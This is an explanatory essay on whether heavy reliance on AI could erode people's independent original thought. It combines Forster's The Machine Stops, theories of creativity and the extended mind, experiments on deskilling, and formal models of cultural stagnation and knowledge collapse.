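# What would happen to a civilisation that stopped having ideas of its own

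## What would count as losing independent original thought?

Independent original thought means producing an idea that no machine supplied first, and being able to defend it. The ability comes in degrees, and a community can have it as well as a person. As people hand more of their writing, research and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), it is reasonable to ask whether a civilisation could lose this ability, and what would happen to later generations if it did. Much of the answer is speculation. The first step is to define the loss, which requires philosophical argument because no measurement can settle it.

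The worry predates computers. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a society whose members live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds and houses them. They spend their days exchanging "ideas" over screens and in short lectures. Vashti, the main character, flies over the Caucasus and Greece, mutters "No ideas here" at each, and pulls down the blind. After the authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, lecturers find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from older ones. One lecturer cries "Beware of first-hand ideas!" and tells his audience to get their ideas second-hand, "and if possible tenth-hand". He recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators instead of studying the event.

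The same society no longer understands the Machine that keeps it alive. The "master brains had perished", and although they left full directions, each successor has mastered only a portion of them. When gasping sounds interrupt the music and the bath water starts to stink, people complain and then get used to it. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself, and nobody knows how to fix it. The Machine stops and the people underground die, though outcasts survive on the surface.

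Forster's story is useful because it depicts several losses in one society that can be considered separately, though it is not evidence that anything like this will happen.

### Four abilities

Vashti's son Kuno is the only character underground who still does all four parts of thinking: choosing a question, generating an idea, judging it, and acting on the judgement. He wants to know whether there is a way to the surface that the authorities do not control. He reasons that the workmen who built the city still breathed outside air, so they must have had ventilation shafts, and that the only space unaccounted for is in the railway tunnels of the top storey. He searches there, finds a gap in the tiles, decides it is the opening he wanted, and climbs. When he tells his mother that he found "a way of my own", she does not understand the phrase.

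A civilisation could in principle lose any one of the four abilities and keep the others. Suppose doctors notice that a heart drug fails in one patient in ten, and choose to study this problem over others. An AI system suggests that a gut bacterium in those patients breaks the drug down before it reaches the blood. The doctors find the bacterium and run a trial in which half the affected patients also take an antibiotic. The drug starts to work in that half, so the doctors change how they prescribe. People chose the question, judged the answer and acted on it, but the AI supplied the hypothesis. If AI supplied every hypothesis for so long that nobody could come up with one unaided, medicine would have lost the second ability and kept the other three.

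Such an arrangement may not be stable, because to judge the hypothesis well, the doctors have to think of what else could explain the result. Perhaps the antibiotic cleared up some infection that was interfering with the drug, and the suspect bacterium had nothing to do with it. Thinking of that rival explanation is itself generating an idea. If the machine supplies the rival explanations too, the doctors are only picking from a list, and they are badly placed to notice what it leaves out. No one has tested this argument on a whole profession, but it suggests that giving up generating ideas without also losing the ability to judge them is harder than the example implies.

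Other combinations are possible. Vashti's neighbours can still judge that the bath water stinks, but they can do nothing about it except file a complaint.

Ceasing to use an ability is also different from no longer having it. A doctor who always consults the machine first may still be perfectly able to think up a hypothesis when the network fails. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an outside aid, which by definition doesn't remove the ability to do it. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. The two look the same from outside until someone removes the aid and sees what the person can do, so it takes experiments of that kind to find out whether offloading tends to turn into deskilling. Over generations, failing to acquire skills probably matters more than losing them, since people who never had a skill are unlikely to miss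 it.

A community can keep the ability to think originally even if nearly all its members lose it, as long as the remaining few can train successors and get a hearing. Medicine already relies on a minority to propose its hypotheses. In Forster's society, the few can do neither. Kuno can think for himself, but the authorities refuse him permission to become a father and threaten to expel him to the surface, so his ability helps nobody else. The people who tend the Machine are competent specialists, but the better each knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and together they cannot repair the Machine they live in.

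### New to whom, and new in what way

Kuno's rebellion begins with a pattern of stars that looks to him like a man with a belt and a sword. Vashti doubts the idea is good but calls it "certainly original". The reader recognises Orion, which people had seen as a human figure for thousands of years.

Whether Kuno had an original idea depends on what "new" means. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Kuno's idea was new only in the first sense, since other people had it long before him.

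Every historically new idea is also new to the person who has it, so a civilisation whose members could no longer have ideas new to themselves would add no new ideas to history. But people could keep rediscovering old ideas with real excitement while adding none to the common stock. That would be a milder loss and easier to overlook, because a rediscovery can feel exactly like a discovery to the person making it.

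Boden also describes a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for the comparison even though Shakespeare made it first, unless an adult was steering the conversation and had already mentioned one or more of the key ideas. How much credit she loses depends on how much the adult contributed. The same applies to a person working with a chatbot. If the chatbot only raised the subject of sleep, the comparison is still the person's own, but if it mentioned knitting, the person contributed much less.

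She also distinguishes three ways that new ideas come about. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. *Exploring* finds new possibilities within an existing style of thought, which she calls a conceptual space, such as a new sonnet or a new line of play in chess. *Transforming* changes the rules of the space so that people can think things they previously could not. She compares exploring to turning off the motorway onto a side road that was already on the map, and transforming to rerouting the motorway. A civilisation that lost only the power to transform would still look productive, because it would keep producing new sonnets and molecules, but it would never arrive at a new form of poem or a new theory of chemistry.

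Boden (2009) argues in *Computer Models of Creativity* that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, in some cases with impressive results. The main obstacle she stresses is judging the value of those results. Programs that altered their own rules at random could already produce startling images, but a person had to pick the best ones in each round because nobody could state aesthetic standards clearly enough for the program to apply them. A shorter version of her essay, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), adds that scientific standards are often clear enough for a program to use by itself, for example in designing drug molecules.

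The computer scientist Alan Bundy, in a comment on the National Humanities Center version, disputes the distinction between exploring and transforming. Rugby players explore what the rules allow. Bundy argues that the officials who rewrite the rules are also exploring, in a larger space of possible rules and guided by safety and entertainment, even though they seem to be transforming the game. With computers, he adds, a human programmer has usually built that larger space and so has done the hard part. If Bundy is right, there is no sharp boundary between rearranging and inventing, and it is more useful to ask how large a space a machine can search and who built it.

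### The objection that no thought is independent

One could object that, by this definition, nobody has ever had independent original thought. People think in languages they did not invent, with concepts they learned from teachers. They also think with tools, and *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* lists writing, diagrams, notebooks and calculators among the aids that helped people remember and calculate long before AI.

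Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the objection its best-known philosophical basis in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address of a museum in his notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They argued that if a process would count as thinking if it happened in the head, it should also count when part of it happens outside. On this view, the notebook is part of Otto's mind, provided he can rely on it, reach it easily and trust it.

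Clark applies this view to AI. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes on his blog an interview in which Clark says that properly integrated outside information counts as part of a person's mind. Clark expects people to get used to this "as we routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." On this view, a person who reaches an idea with a well-integrated assistant has still done their own thinking, because the assistant is part of their mind. Clark does not treat every connection as an extension, though. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They concluded that the chatbot's own mind, so to speak, did not extend into that library.

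A system that proposes ideas is a different kind of aid from Otto's notebook, which only gives back what Otto wrote in it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that early work on the extended mind relied on examples of memory, where a good aid keeps its contents unchanged. A potter's ideas take shape as the clay responds, but the potter is still the only one in the workshop with a purpose. With generative AI, they write, the clay begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements.

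Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's stroke without the player noticing. The player feels in full control, but the stroke is partly the racket's. Philosophers used to take a user no longer noticing a tool as a sign that it had become part of the user, and by that test the whole stroke would count as the player's. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call work "midtended" when a system's contributions enter into what a person intends while the person keeps some sense of being the author.

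Midtended work varies a great deal. In the paper's opening example, a speaker who finds the philosopher Gilles Deleuze hard to read can't find the right word, and a colleague offers "abstruse". The speaker already held the opinion and lacked only the word. Someone who hasn't read Deleuze might instead accept from a machine an opinion they would have reached only by reading him. People may adopt such suggestions because they sound familiar, or out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. Requiring people to be able to defend an idea separates these cases fairly well, because the speaker can explain what makes the writing abstruse, while the person who took the opinion from a machine has to go back to it for an explanation.

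A student who repeats a teacher is no more independent than one who repeats a chatbot, so for a single person there may be no good reason to count a machine's help differently from a teacher's. For a community there is a reason. A teacher's ideas came from that teacher or some earlier person, and the community that produced that person can produce others who think of new ideas. If machines supply all the ideas, the community may no longer contain anyone able to do so.

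A defender of the extended mind can reply that the machines are members of the community, so the community has lost no original thought as long as they run. No experiment could refute this, because it is a decision about where to draw a boundary. But the important question is what the people could still do if the machines failed or were wrong, and counting the two together hides the answer.

### Machines that rework and machines that invent

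How much the loss would matter depends on what the machines can do, which depends partly on how they learn. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, begins as billions of adjustable numbers with no useful pattern. In training, the model receives the start of a human-written passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate this with the opening question of Clark and Chalmers's paper, "Where does the mind stop and the rest of the world begin?" Before training, the model might complete "the rest of the world" with "Paris". Later it might produce "start", which is close to the correct word, "begin". After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. After a vast number of corrections, the model can continue new passages. It writes by choosing a likely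 word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

People then compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more common. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a program that has to run. This training can reward solutions that no person ever wrote down.

The method used to train a language model does not by itself show whether the model can go beyond what people put in. Learning from human text in the first stage does not rule this out, because people also learn from other people's sentences. Training on checkable tasks does not prove it, and neither does producing a sentence nobody has written before, since that sentence may contain no new idea. Evidence from mathematics and the sciences is needed to establish what present systems have discovered.

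There are therefore two cases to distinguish. With *derivative machines*, AI systems only restate or recombine what people have already thought, and never produce anything both new and worth having. With *inventive machines*, they produce ideas that are new to the world and correct or valuable. Boden's combining can occur in either case. Comparing the atom to the solar system joined two familiar things and gave physicists something new, so a machine that did the same would be inventive.

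Most long-run predictions depend on which case holds. If the machines are derivative and people stop contributing, the stock of ideas stops growing. An essay in UnHerd describes Forster's society in this way, as living off the creations of earlier ages, and compares it to chatbots. Such a machine could still help the doctors by finding their bacterium in a forgotten paper. But it could only rearrange old answers if a disease were unlike any that people had ever thought about, and the doctors would have no answers of their own.

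If the machines are inventive, medicine could keep advancing after people stop forming hypotheses. The outcome would then depend on the other three abilities: whether people can still choose what to work on, tell a good answer from a bad one, and act on what they decide. Whether they would also lose something simply by no longer having ideas themselves is a separate question about value. Whether or not the machines are inventive, people who cannot think without them would be in much the same trouble when the machines stop.

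Both cases could also hold at once. Machines may invent first in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or parts of drug design, while they continue to rework old material in ethics, politics and art, where people disagree about what a good answer is. A forecast about science would then be a poor guide to the future of ethics, politics or art.

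## Does relying on machines for ideas weaken people's ability to have their own?

Suppose the doctors who study the heart drug start asking an AI system for every hypothesis. Their offloading becomes deskilling if older doctors lose the ability to form hypotheses through lack of practice, or if younger ones never develop it because they had the AI from their first day. The loss becomes lasting if those younger doctors train their successors, because they can't teach a skill they never learned.

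Experiments show that people readily offload mental work, and there is some evidence that particular skills weaken as a result. Nobody has followed a profession using this kind of AI from one generation to the next, so claims about lasting loss of ability rest on formal models and argument.

### Taking the AI away

The simplest test is to let people use AI for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, did this with 61 university students. On the first day, everyone did two tasks unaided. They had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and they also proposed new product features, such as functions for virtual-reality glasses. For the next five days, 31 students used ChatGPT while the other 30 worked without it. Everyone worked unaided again on the seventh day, and did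 another creative-uses task 30 days after the experiment. Raters who did not know which group a student was in scored 3,302 ideas and 427 product solutions.

On the sixth day, students using ChatGPT averaged 39.8 for the novelty of the uses they gave for objects, against 14.8 for the control group. A day later, without ChatGPT, they averaged 17.6 against 13.0, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper concludes that their creativity returned to its baseline.

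Pulse Nigeria's headline, *Using ChatGPT Could Permanently Damage Your Creativity, New Study Claims* (2026), is therefore wrong about the experiment. The former users did no worse than the control group and may have done slightly better. The paper's text reports no difference in novelty at 30 days, but its table of statistical tests shows a significant difference in favour of the former users.

After 30 days, the former users' ideas still resembled one another more than the control group's did, scoring 0.39 against 0.33 on a measure that gives 1 to texts with the same meaning. *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a review that pools many experiments, also suggests that similarity may outlast the use of AI. Someone who has an idea without AI may therefore still be drawing on suggestions it made weeks earlier. But the 30-day result comes from one short task and 61 students, so it needs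 repeating.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a larger study, did find some harm. It reports two experiments with a total of 1,100 participants, one on producing many ideas and the other on finding the single answer that fits. Some participants got ideas from a large language model (LLM), some got strategies from one, and a control group had no help. After a delay, everyone worked unaided. Neither kind of help made people more original or productive later, and those given strategies did worse than the control group. The exposure was brief, so they may have been following unhelpful advice rather than losing an ability.

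The best-known experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab. Chayka describes it in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (The New Yorker, 2025). More than fifty students wrote essays on broad questions, one group using ChatGPT, another a search engine, and the third no aid. Sensors on the scalp recorded less brain activity in the ChatGPT group than in either of the others, and in one round 80 percent of the ChatGPT users could not quote from the essays they had just produced. When ChatGPT users wrote without it in a fourth session, their brain activity did not fully match that of people used to writing unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that prolonged use may impair engagement and learning.

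*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) raises serious doubts about that conclusion. The study's sample was small for the number of comparisons, its analysis of the brain recordings had several methodological problems, and it gave too little detail for others to reproduce it. It also gave inconsistent results for which group quoted more accurately after switching. Only 18 students returned for the fourth session, the most important one for judging lasting effects. Offloading work to a tool would be expected to lower brain activity whether or not it does any harm, and being unable to quote an essay is a failure of memory, which is different from being unable to have ideas.

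### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The best evidence of deskilling among experienced workers comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations that doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

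The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each, so a few months of AI use may be enough to weaken a well-practised skill. But the study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could account for part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors notice something on a screen, which is different from having ideas. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google researchers, cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual decline in expertise.

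The evidence on learners includes randomised trials. In one, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group on practice problems but 17 percent lower on an exam they took without it, apparently because they had used it to get answers. Students whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help did even better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam.

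Studies of programmers have found a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those without one. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that developers worked faster with an LLM but were then slower at tasks that required them to understand the code, such as finding bugs. That study had at most 35 participants, so its findings are tentative. The developers generally knew that they understood the generated code less well, which suggests that people can notice a gap in their understanding while it is still small.

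Finding a bug resembles original thinking because a programmer has to imagine what could have caused the failure before testing whether it did, just as the doctors had to imagine what else could have made their drug start working. But none of these studies of doctors, students and programmers tested whether people became less able to produce ideas new to the world, or even to themselves. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) propose ways to measure such a loss over time separately from what AI adds while people use it, but their research programme has no long-run results yet.

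### Why people might offload even if they would rather not

Even if offloading weakens people's abilities and they notice, they may have reason to continue. A student who writes her own essays competes for the same university places as students who don't, and she can't improve her position by abstaining alone. She might prefer that everyone wrote their own essays and still be right to use AI while others do. Denton and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen at work, as AI lets people produce more, employers come to expect more, and the tool becomes a practical necessity.

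AI can also make effort less worthwhile, even for people who still have their skills. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with professional illustrators. With AI, the quality of their work rose quickly at first, but further effort then improved it much less than it would have without AI. Many chose to stop early and accept a worse final picture.

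*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) formally models how individually sensible choices could slow a whole culture's development. The model follows an earlier one of how skills accumulate. In each round, called a generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. If that person has skill *z*, a learner's skill is drawn at random from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak is at *z* − α and its spread is β. Most learners fall short of the person they copy, but a few may surpass them, and the next generation copies the best of those.

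The model assumes that AI reduces both α and β. People can use AI as a *complement*, taking suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a *substitute*, leaving most of the work to it. In one comparison, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half.

A worked example shows why this matters. With *N* learners copying the same person, the average learner ends up at *z* − α + 0.58β, while the best can expect to reach *z* − α + β(ln *N* + 0.58). The spread therefore matters far more for the best learner than for the average one. If *N* is 1,000, and α is 5 and β is 1 without AI (values picked only for illustration), the results are:

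| How everyone uses AI | Average learner, relative to the person copied | Best learner, relative to the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.4 below | 2.5 above |
| Complement | 3.5 below | 3.1 above |
| Substitute | 2.2 below | 1.2 above |

Using AI as a substitute for one's own thinking is best for the average person today, but it advances the frontier most slowly. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a population that uses AI this way starts ahead of one that uses it as a complement, but falls behind after 18 generations of learning.

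Next, the model lets people copy each other's way of using AI. Each person meets another at random and is more likely to adopt that person's habit the more skilled the other person is. Substitute users have the higher average skill in every generation, so their habit spreads until everyone has it. As it spreads, they benefit from copying exceptional performers, who are more likely to come from the other ways of working. Doshi and Hauser describe a similar dilemma in PsyPost's *New study on AI-assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*. A writer who uses AI gets a story that readers judge more creative, but if all writers use it, their stories together contain less that is new.

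Group boundaries can change the outcome. The researchers divided 1,000 people into three groups, with some early complement users in one and some early substitute users in another. When 85 percent of encounters were within a person's own group, complement use lasted long enough for its advantage to show, and other groups then copied the more successful one. With different settings, complement use spread this way reliably only when the proportion was above 90 percent. Few professions today seem that closed to outside influence, particularly when they use the same few AI systems.

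The result depends on the model's assumptions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that neither their model nor the older one it extends has strong empirical validation. Their model has a single AI system whose effects never change. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning so much that culture reaches a very high level before it stalls, and that better systems might by then restore the variety.

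The assumption that AI always narrows the range of results applies best to machines that produce derivative work. Inventive machines could widen that range, and the culture might then not stall. But they would put more pressure on individuals to use them, because anyone who refused would be competing against better ideas as well as faster work.

### Who would train the next generation

Much of the training that passes a skill from one generation to the next happens at work. A junior lawyer who drafts routine contracts for a senior one, for example, also learns which clauses cause trouble and which clients to worry about. Economists call this know-how *tacit knowledge*. It is hard to write down, and people usually learn it by working beside someone who has it.

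In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide (2025) argues that AI could disrupt the passing of knowledge from senior to junior workers by automating entry-level work. Senior workers can then do more without juniors, which raises output immediately. But juniors lose the tasks they would have learned from, so they know less when they become senior and have less to pass on. A firm has little reason to avoid automating these tasks, because much of the benefit of training someone goes to later employers and to the people the trainee will eventually teach.

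Ide's rough calculations suggest that this could lower the long-run growth of output per person in the United States by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. These figures come from a model, not from measurements of what AI has done. A loss of that size would slow progress rather than make expertise disappear. Ide also considers AI assistants that give inexperienced workers some of the know-how they missed, which offset part of the loss but can also make young people less willing to learn by hand.

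The same argument applies to original thought, perhaps more strongly. Doctoral students learn to choose good problems largely by working on problems their supervisors chose and finding out why some of them led nowhere. If an AI system does that work, the supervisor may publish more while the student learns less about choosing problems. This is plausible, but no one has measured it.

Whether the decline would continue or level off depends on what society puts back in. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe human ability *H* with a simple equation. Practice raises it, offloading wears it down, and outside efforts such as education add to it. If people offload a share *u* of their mental work, ability settles at

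*H* = [*a*(1 − *u*) + *r*] / (*bu*),

where *a* is the benefit of practice, *b* the rate of decay and *r* the contribution of education. With *a* and *b* both set to 1 and no extra education, raising *u* from one half to four fifths lowers *H* from 1 to 0.25. Setting *r* to 0.5 brings it back to about 0.88. The decline follows directly from the assumption that offloading erodes ability, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to have validated the equation against data. But it does show that heavy offloading need not produce a large loss if schools and employers make up for the missing practice. In Ide's model, entry-level automation removes part of that practice.

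### Earlier alarms about tools

People have worried before that a tool would weaken the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks instead of their own memory. He was partly right, since few literate people today can recite an epic. But writing also let people compare arguments side by side and build on the work of earlier generations. According to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026), defenders of AI argue more generally that fears of cultural decline accompany every new technology.

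The evidence on calculators is better, because researchers tested pupils without them. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 studies. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use appeared to hinder them. This fits the idea that a tool does more harm to people who are still learning the skill it replaces.

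There is also direct evidence that offloading can free the mind for something else. In Storm and Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), people studied one computer file and then another. Those who saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second, apparently because they no longer had to hold on to the first. The experiment tested memory for lists of words, so it is far from showing that people who offload old problems will solve new ones.

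The board game Go offers a closer example, since Go programs can come up with new ideas, though only within the game. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed the best humans, the players made better decisions and more moves that had not appeared in earlier games. They may have learned some of those moves from the programs rather than thinking of them independently. But professionals have to play tournaments without help, so they had a strong reason to understand the programs' moves.

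Writing and calculators are weaker precedents for AI than they first appear. Sourati (2026) points out that earlier technologies mainly stored or retrieved information, while LLMs also take part in reasoning and in justifying conclusions. A calculator multiplies the numbers, but the pupil still has to work out which numbers to multiply. If an AI system can also set up the problem, the freed effort has to go to something the system does not do. Mikeda, in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, proposes that routine users put more effort into managing the AI and polishing its output, and less into judging whether an idea is original. If that is right, effort moves away from the abilities people need to form their own ideas. The proposal is theoretical, and experiments so far have not settled it.

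### Ways of using AI that preserve skill

How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. Wong and Qiu (2026), in *Think first, ChatGPT later*, asked 196 university students to improve a product. One group worked alone, and another used ChatGPT however they liked, most often telling it to produce the solution. A third group had to come up with their own ideas first and then use ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, everyone invented a product without any help. The students who had used ChatGPT freely did about as well as those who had worked alone, while the students who had thought first were more creative than either group.

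This is the most encouraging of the trials, because it tested unaided creativity and found a gain from AI. It covered only two tasks, so it can't show whether the gain would last for months. Other studies had similar results. The Turkish students who received hints avoided the loss that came with ready-made answers, and the programmers who asked their assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who asked it to write the code. *New Tulane study finds generative AI can boost employee creativity* (Dunaway, 2025) reports a workplace experiment in which AI made employees more creative only if they thought critically about their own work, but the experiment measured their creativity while they had the AI.

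On the first task, however, the students who thought first were less creative than those who used ChatGPT freely, and no more creative than those who worked alone. Anyone competing on that task would have had good reason to skip the thinking. A school can remove that reason by testing pupils without the AI, as Go tournaments do for professionals. An employer with a deadline has less incentive to test workers without it. AI companies may not correct for this either because, as Denton and colleagues point out, they train their systems largely on how satisfied users are at the time, which is a poor measure of what those users will be able to do later.

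## Could shared knowledge decay when people stop working things out?

When a doctor works out why a heart drug fails in one of her patients, that patient gets a better prescription, and other doctors may learn something from a conversation or a published case report. If an AI system gives her the right prescription straight away, the patient does just as well, but the other doctors learn nothing. One missing case report hardly matters, but if every doctor stops writing them, shared medical knowledge could shrink, even though each doctor made a sensible choice and none lost any skill.

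*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model in which a community's shared knowledge can vanish even while AI gives everyone excellent personal advice. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. Researchers have measured only one step in its argument, which is that people post less on some public websites now that they can ask a chatbot.

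### A private answer and a small public contribution

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is what everyone in the community can use, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as this patient's symptoms or this investor's appetite for risk. Context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who has recorded every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

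People produce general knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something about the software that could help many others. But her reward is the fix, and what she adds to shared knowledge is too small to make any difference to her, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

In the basic version of the model, the AI supplies only the context-specific part. It tells the programmer how to fix her bug, so she puts in less effort and produces less of the by-product. Each person weighs the advice correctly and gains by taking it, given what the community already knows, but people who come later are worse off because they inherit a smaller stock of shared knowledge.

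Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use *knowledge collapse* to mean a lasting state in which general knowledge has vanished. Other writers, such as Peterson, use the phrase for a different problem, a narrowing of the ideas in circulation.

### How the stock rises and falls

Call the stock of general knowledge *X*. Strictly speaking, it measures how precisely people know some fact about the world that keeps changing, so a larger *X* means less uncertainty. From one period to the next, it follows the rule

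1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *d*.

*C* is everything people contribute in one period. It depends on how hard each person works, how much that work reveals about the general question, and how many people pool their findings. *X* + *C* is what people know at the end of the period, and 1/(*X* + *C*) is their uncertainty. The drift, *d*, is the extra uncertainty from changes in the world in the meantime. For example, new diseases appear and banks invent new financial products.

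Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock is 4, the drift is 0.05 and people contribute 1 each period. Their contribution raises the stock to 5, which makes uncertainty 1/5. Drift then raises uncertainty to 0.25, or 1/4, so the stock returns to 4. If people contribute only 0.5, the stock falls towards about 2.92. If they contribute nothing, uncertainty grows by 0.05 every period. The stock drops to 2 after five periods, 1 after fifteen and 0.19 after a hundred, and keeps falling towards zero.

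The stock also determines how often people get the general part of a decision right, within a fixed margin of error. They are right 95 percent of the time when the stock is 4, 91 percent when it is 2.92, and 34 percent when it is 0.19. Halving the contributions therefore does little damage by itself.

In this model, shared knowledge decays only because the world changes and makes it outdated. The model leaves out forgetting, so if the world stayed the same, the stock of knowledge would never shrink, even if nobody added to it. The model therefore suits medicine, finance and software better than geometry, where old theorems stay true but people could still lose the ability to prove them.

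### When less knowledge leads to less effort

Shared knowledge can collapse because the less of it there is, the less worthwhile it is to work things out. A doctor gains little by studying her patient closely if nobody understands the disease. She therefore puts in less work and adds less to what is known, which leaves the next doctors with less knowledge and even less reason to try.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to changes in the reward for effort. In the model, effort *e* lowers a person's payoff by *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1. If α is barely above 1, each extra hour of work is hardly more burdensome than the one before, so a small change in the reward changes effort a lot. This responsiveness, or elasticity, is 1/(α − 1). A collapse is stable only if α − 1 is below 1/4, which means that a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort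 by more than 4 percent.

The number four comes from what happens when the stock is nearly gone. If a tiny stock halves, people can maintain it with about a quarter of the previous contribution, because there is less knowledge to go out of date. The reward for effort falls by about 29 percent, to 0.71 of its previous level, because it varies with the square root of a small stock. If responsiveness is exactly four, effort also falls to a quarter, because 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.25. If people respond more strongly, they contribute too little to maintain even the smaller stock, and it keeps shrinking. If they respond less strongly, they contribute more than enough and the stock grows back.

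The threshold is higher if effort has diminishing returns. When contributions grow with the square root of effort, for instance, responsiveness has to exceed eight.

The table below adds the feedback to the invented example, using a simplified version of the model. The first column gives the proportion by which AI directly cuts effort, and the other columns show where a stock that began at 4 ends up.

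| Direct cut in effort from AI | Effort does not depend on the stock | Responsiveness of 2 | Responsiveness of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| 60 percent | 2.64 | 2.45 | 1.35 |
| Two thirds | 2.42 | 2.20 | 0 |

In the last column, a slightly deeper cut takes the stock from 1.35 to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the full model can collapse just as abruptly. When people are this responsive, a high stock of knowledge can survive only up to a certain level of AI accuracy. Even below that level, a community that starts with too little knowledge gradually loses it all, and the minimum it needs to start with rises as AI becomes more accurate. If responsiveness is below four, any community that starts with some knowledge ends up at the same positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate.

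A responsiveness above four is high, meaning that people cut their effort by more than a third when the reward falls by 10 percent. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the whole result depends on this number and that the paper does not measure it. They expect it to vary between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers need licences, face lawsuits and care about their reputations, so they are unlikely to abandon their training because a machine answers well. People who learn something only to get a task done may cut their effort more. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where compulsory years of training stop effort from falling very far.

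Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing firms or regions that adopt capable AI at different times, and measuring how much people contribute to shared repositories and documentation. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop contributing, because they expect the second group to matter more for collapse. Such a study would probably cover only a few years, whereas the model describes the long run, when norms and schools may also have changed.

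### Why better advice can leave people worse off

More accurate AI can first help people and then harm them. Suppose a decision succeeds only if both parts of it are right. Without AI, people get the general part right 95 percent of the time and the details of their own case 68 percent of the time, so about 65 percent of decisions succeed. A fairly good AI raises the second figure to 95 percent. People contribute half as much, the stock slips to 2.92, and the first figure falls to 91 percent. Now 87 percent of decisions succeed. A perfect AI would raise the second figure to 100 percent, but if people then contributed nothing for a hundred periods, the first would fall to 34 percent, and so would the overall success rate. (These figures are also invented, and they leave out the effort that people save.)

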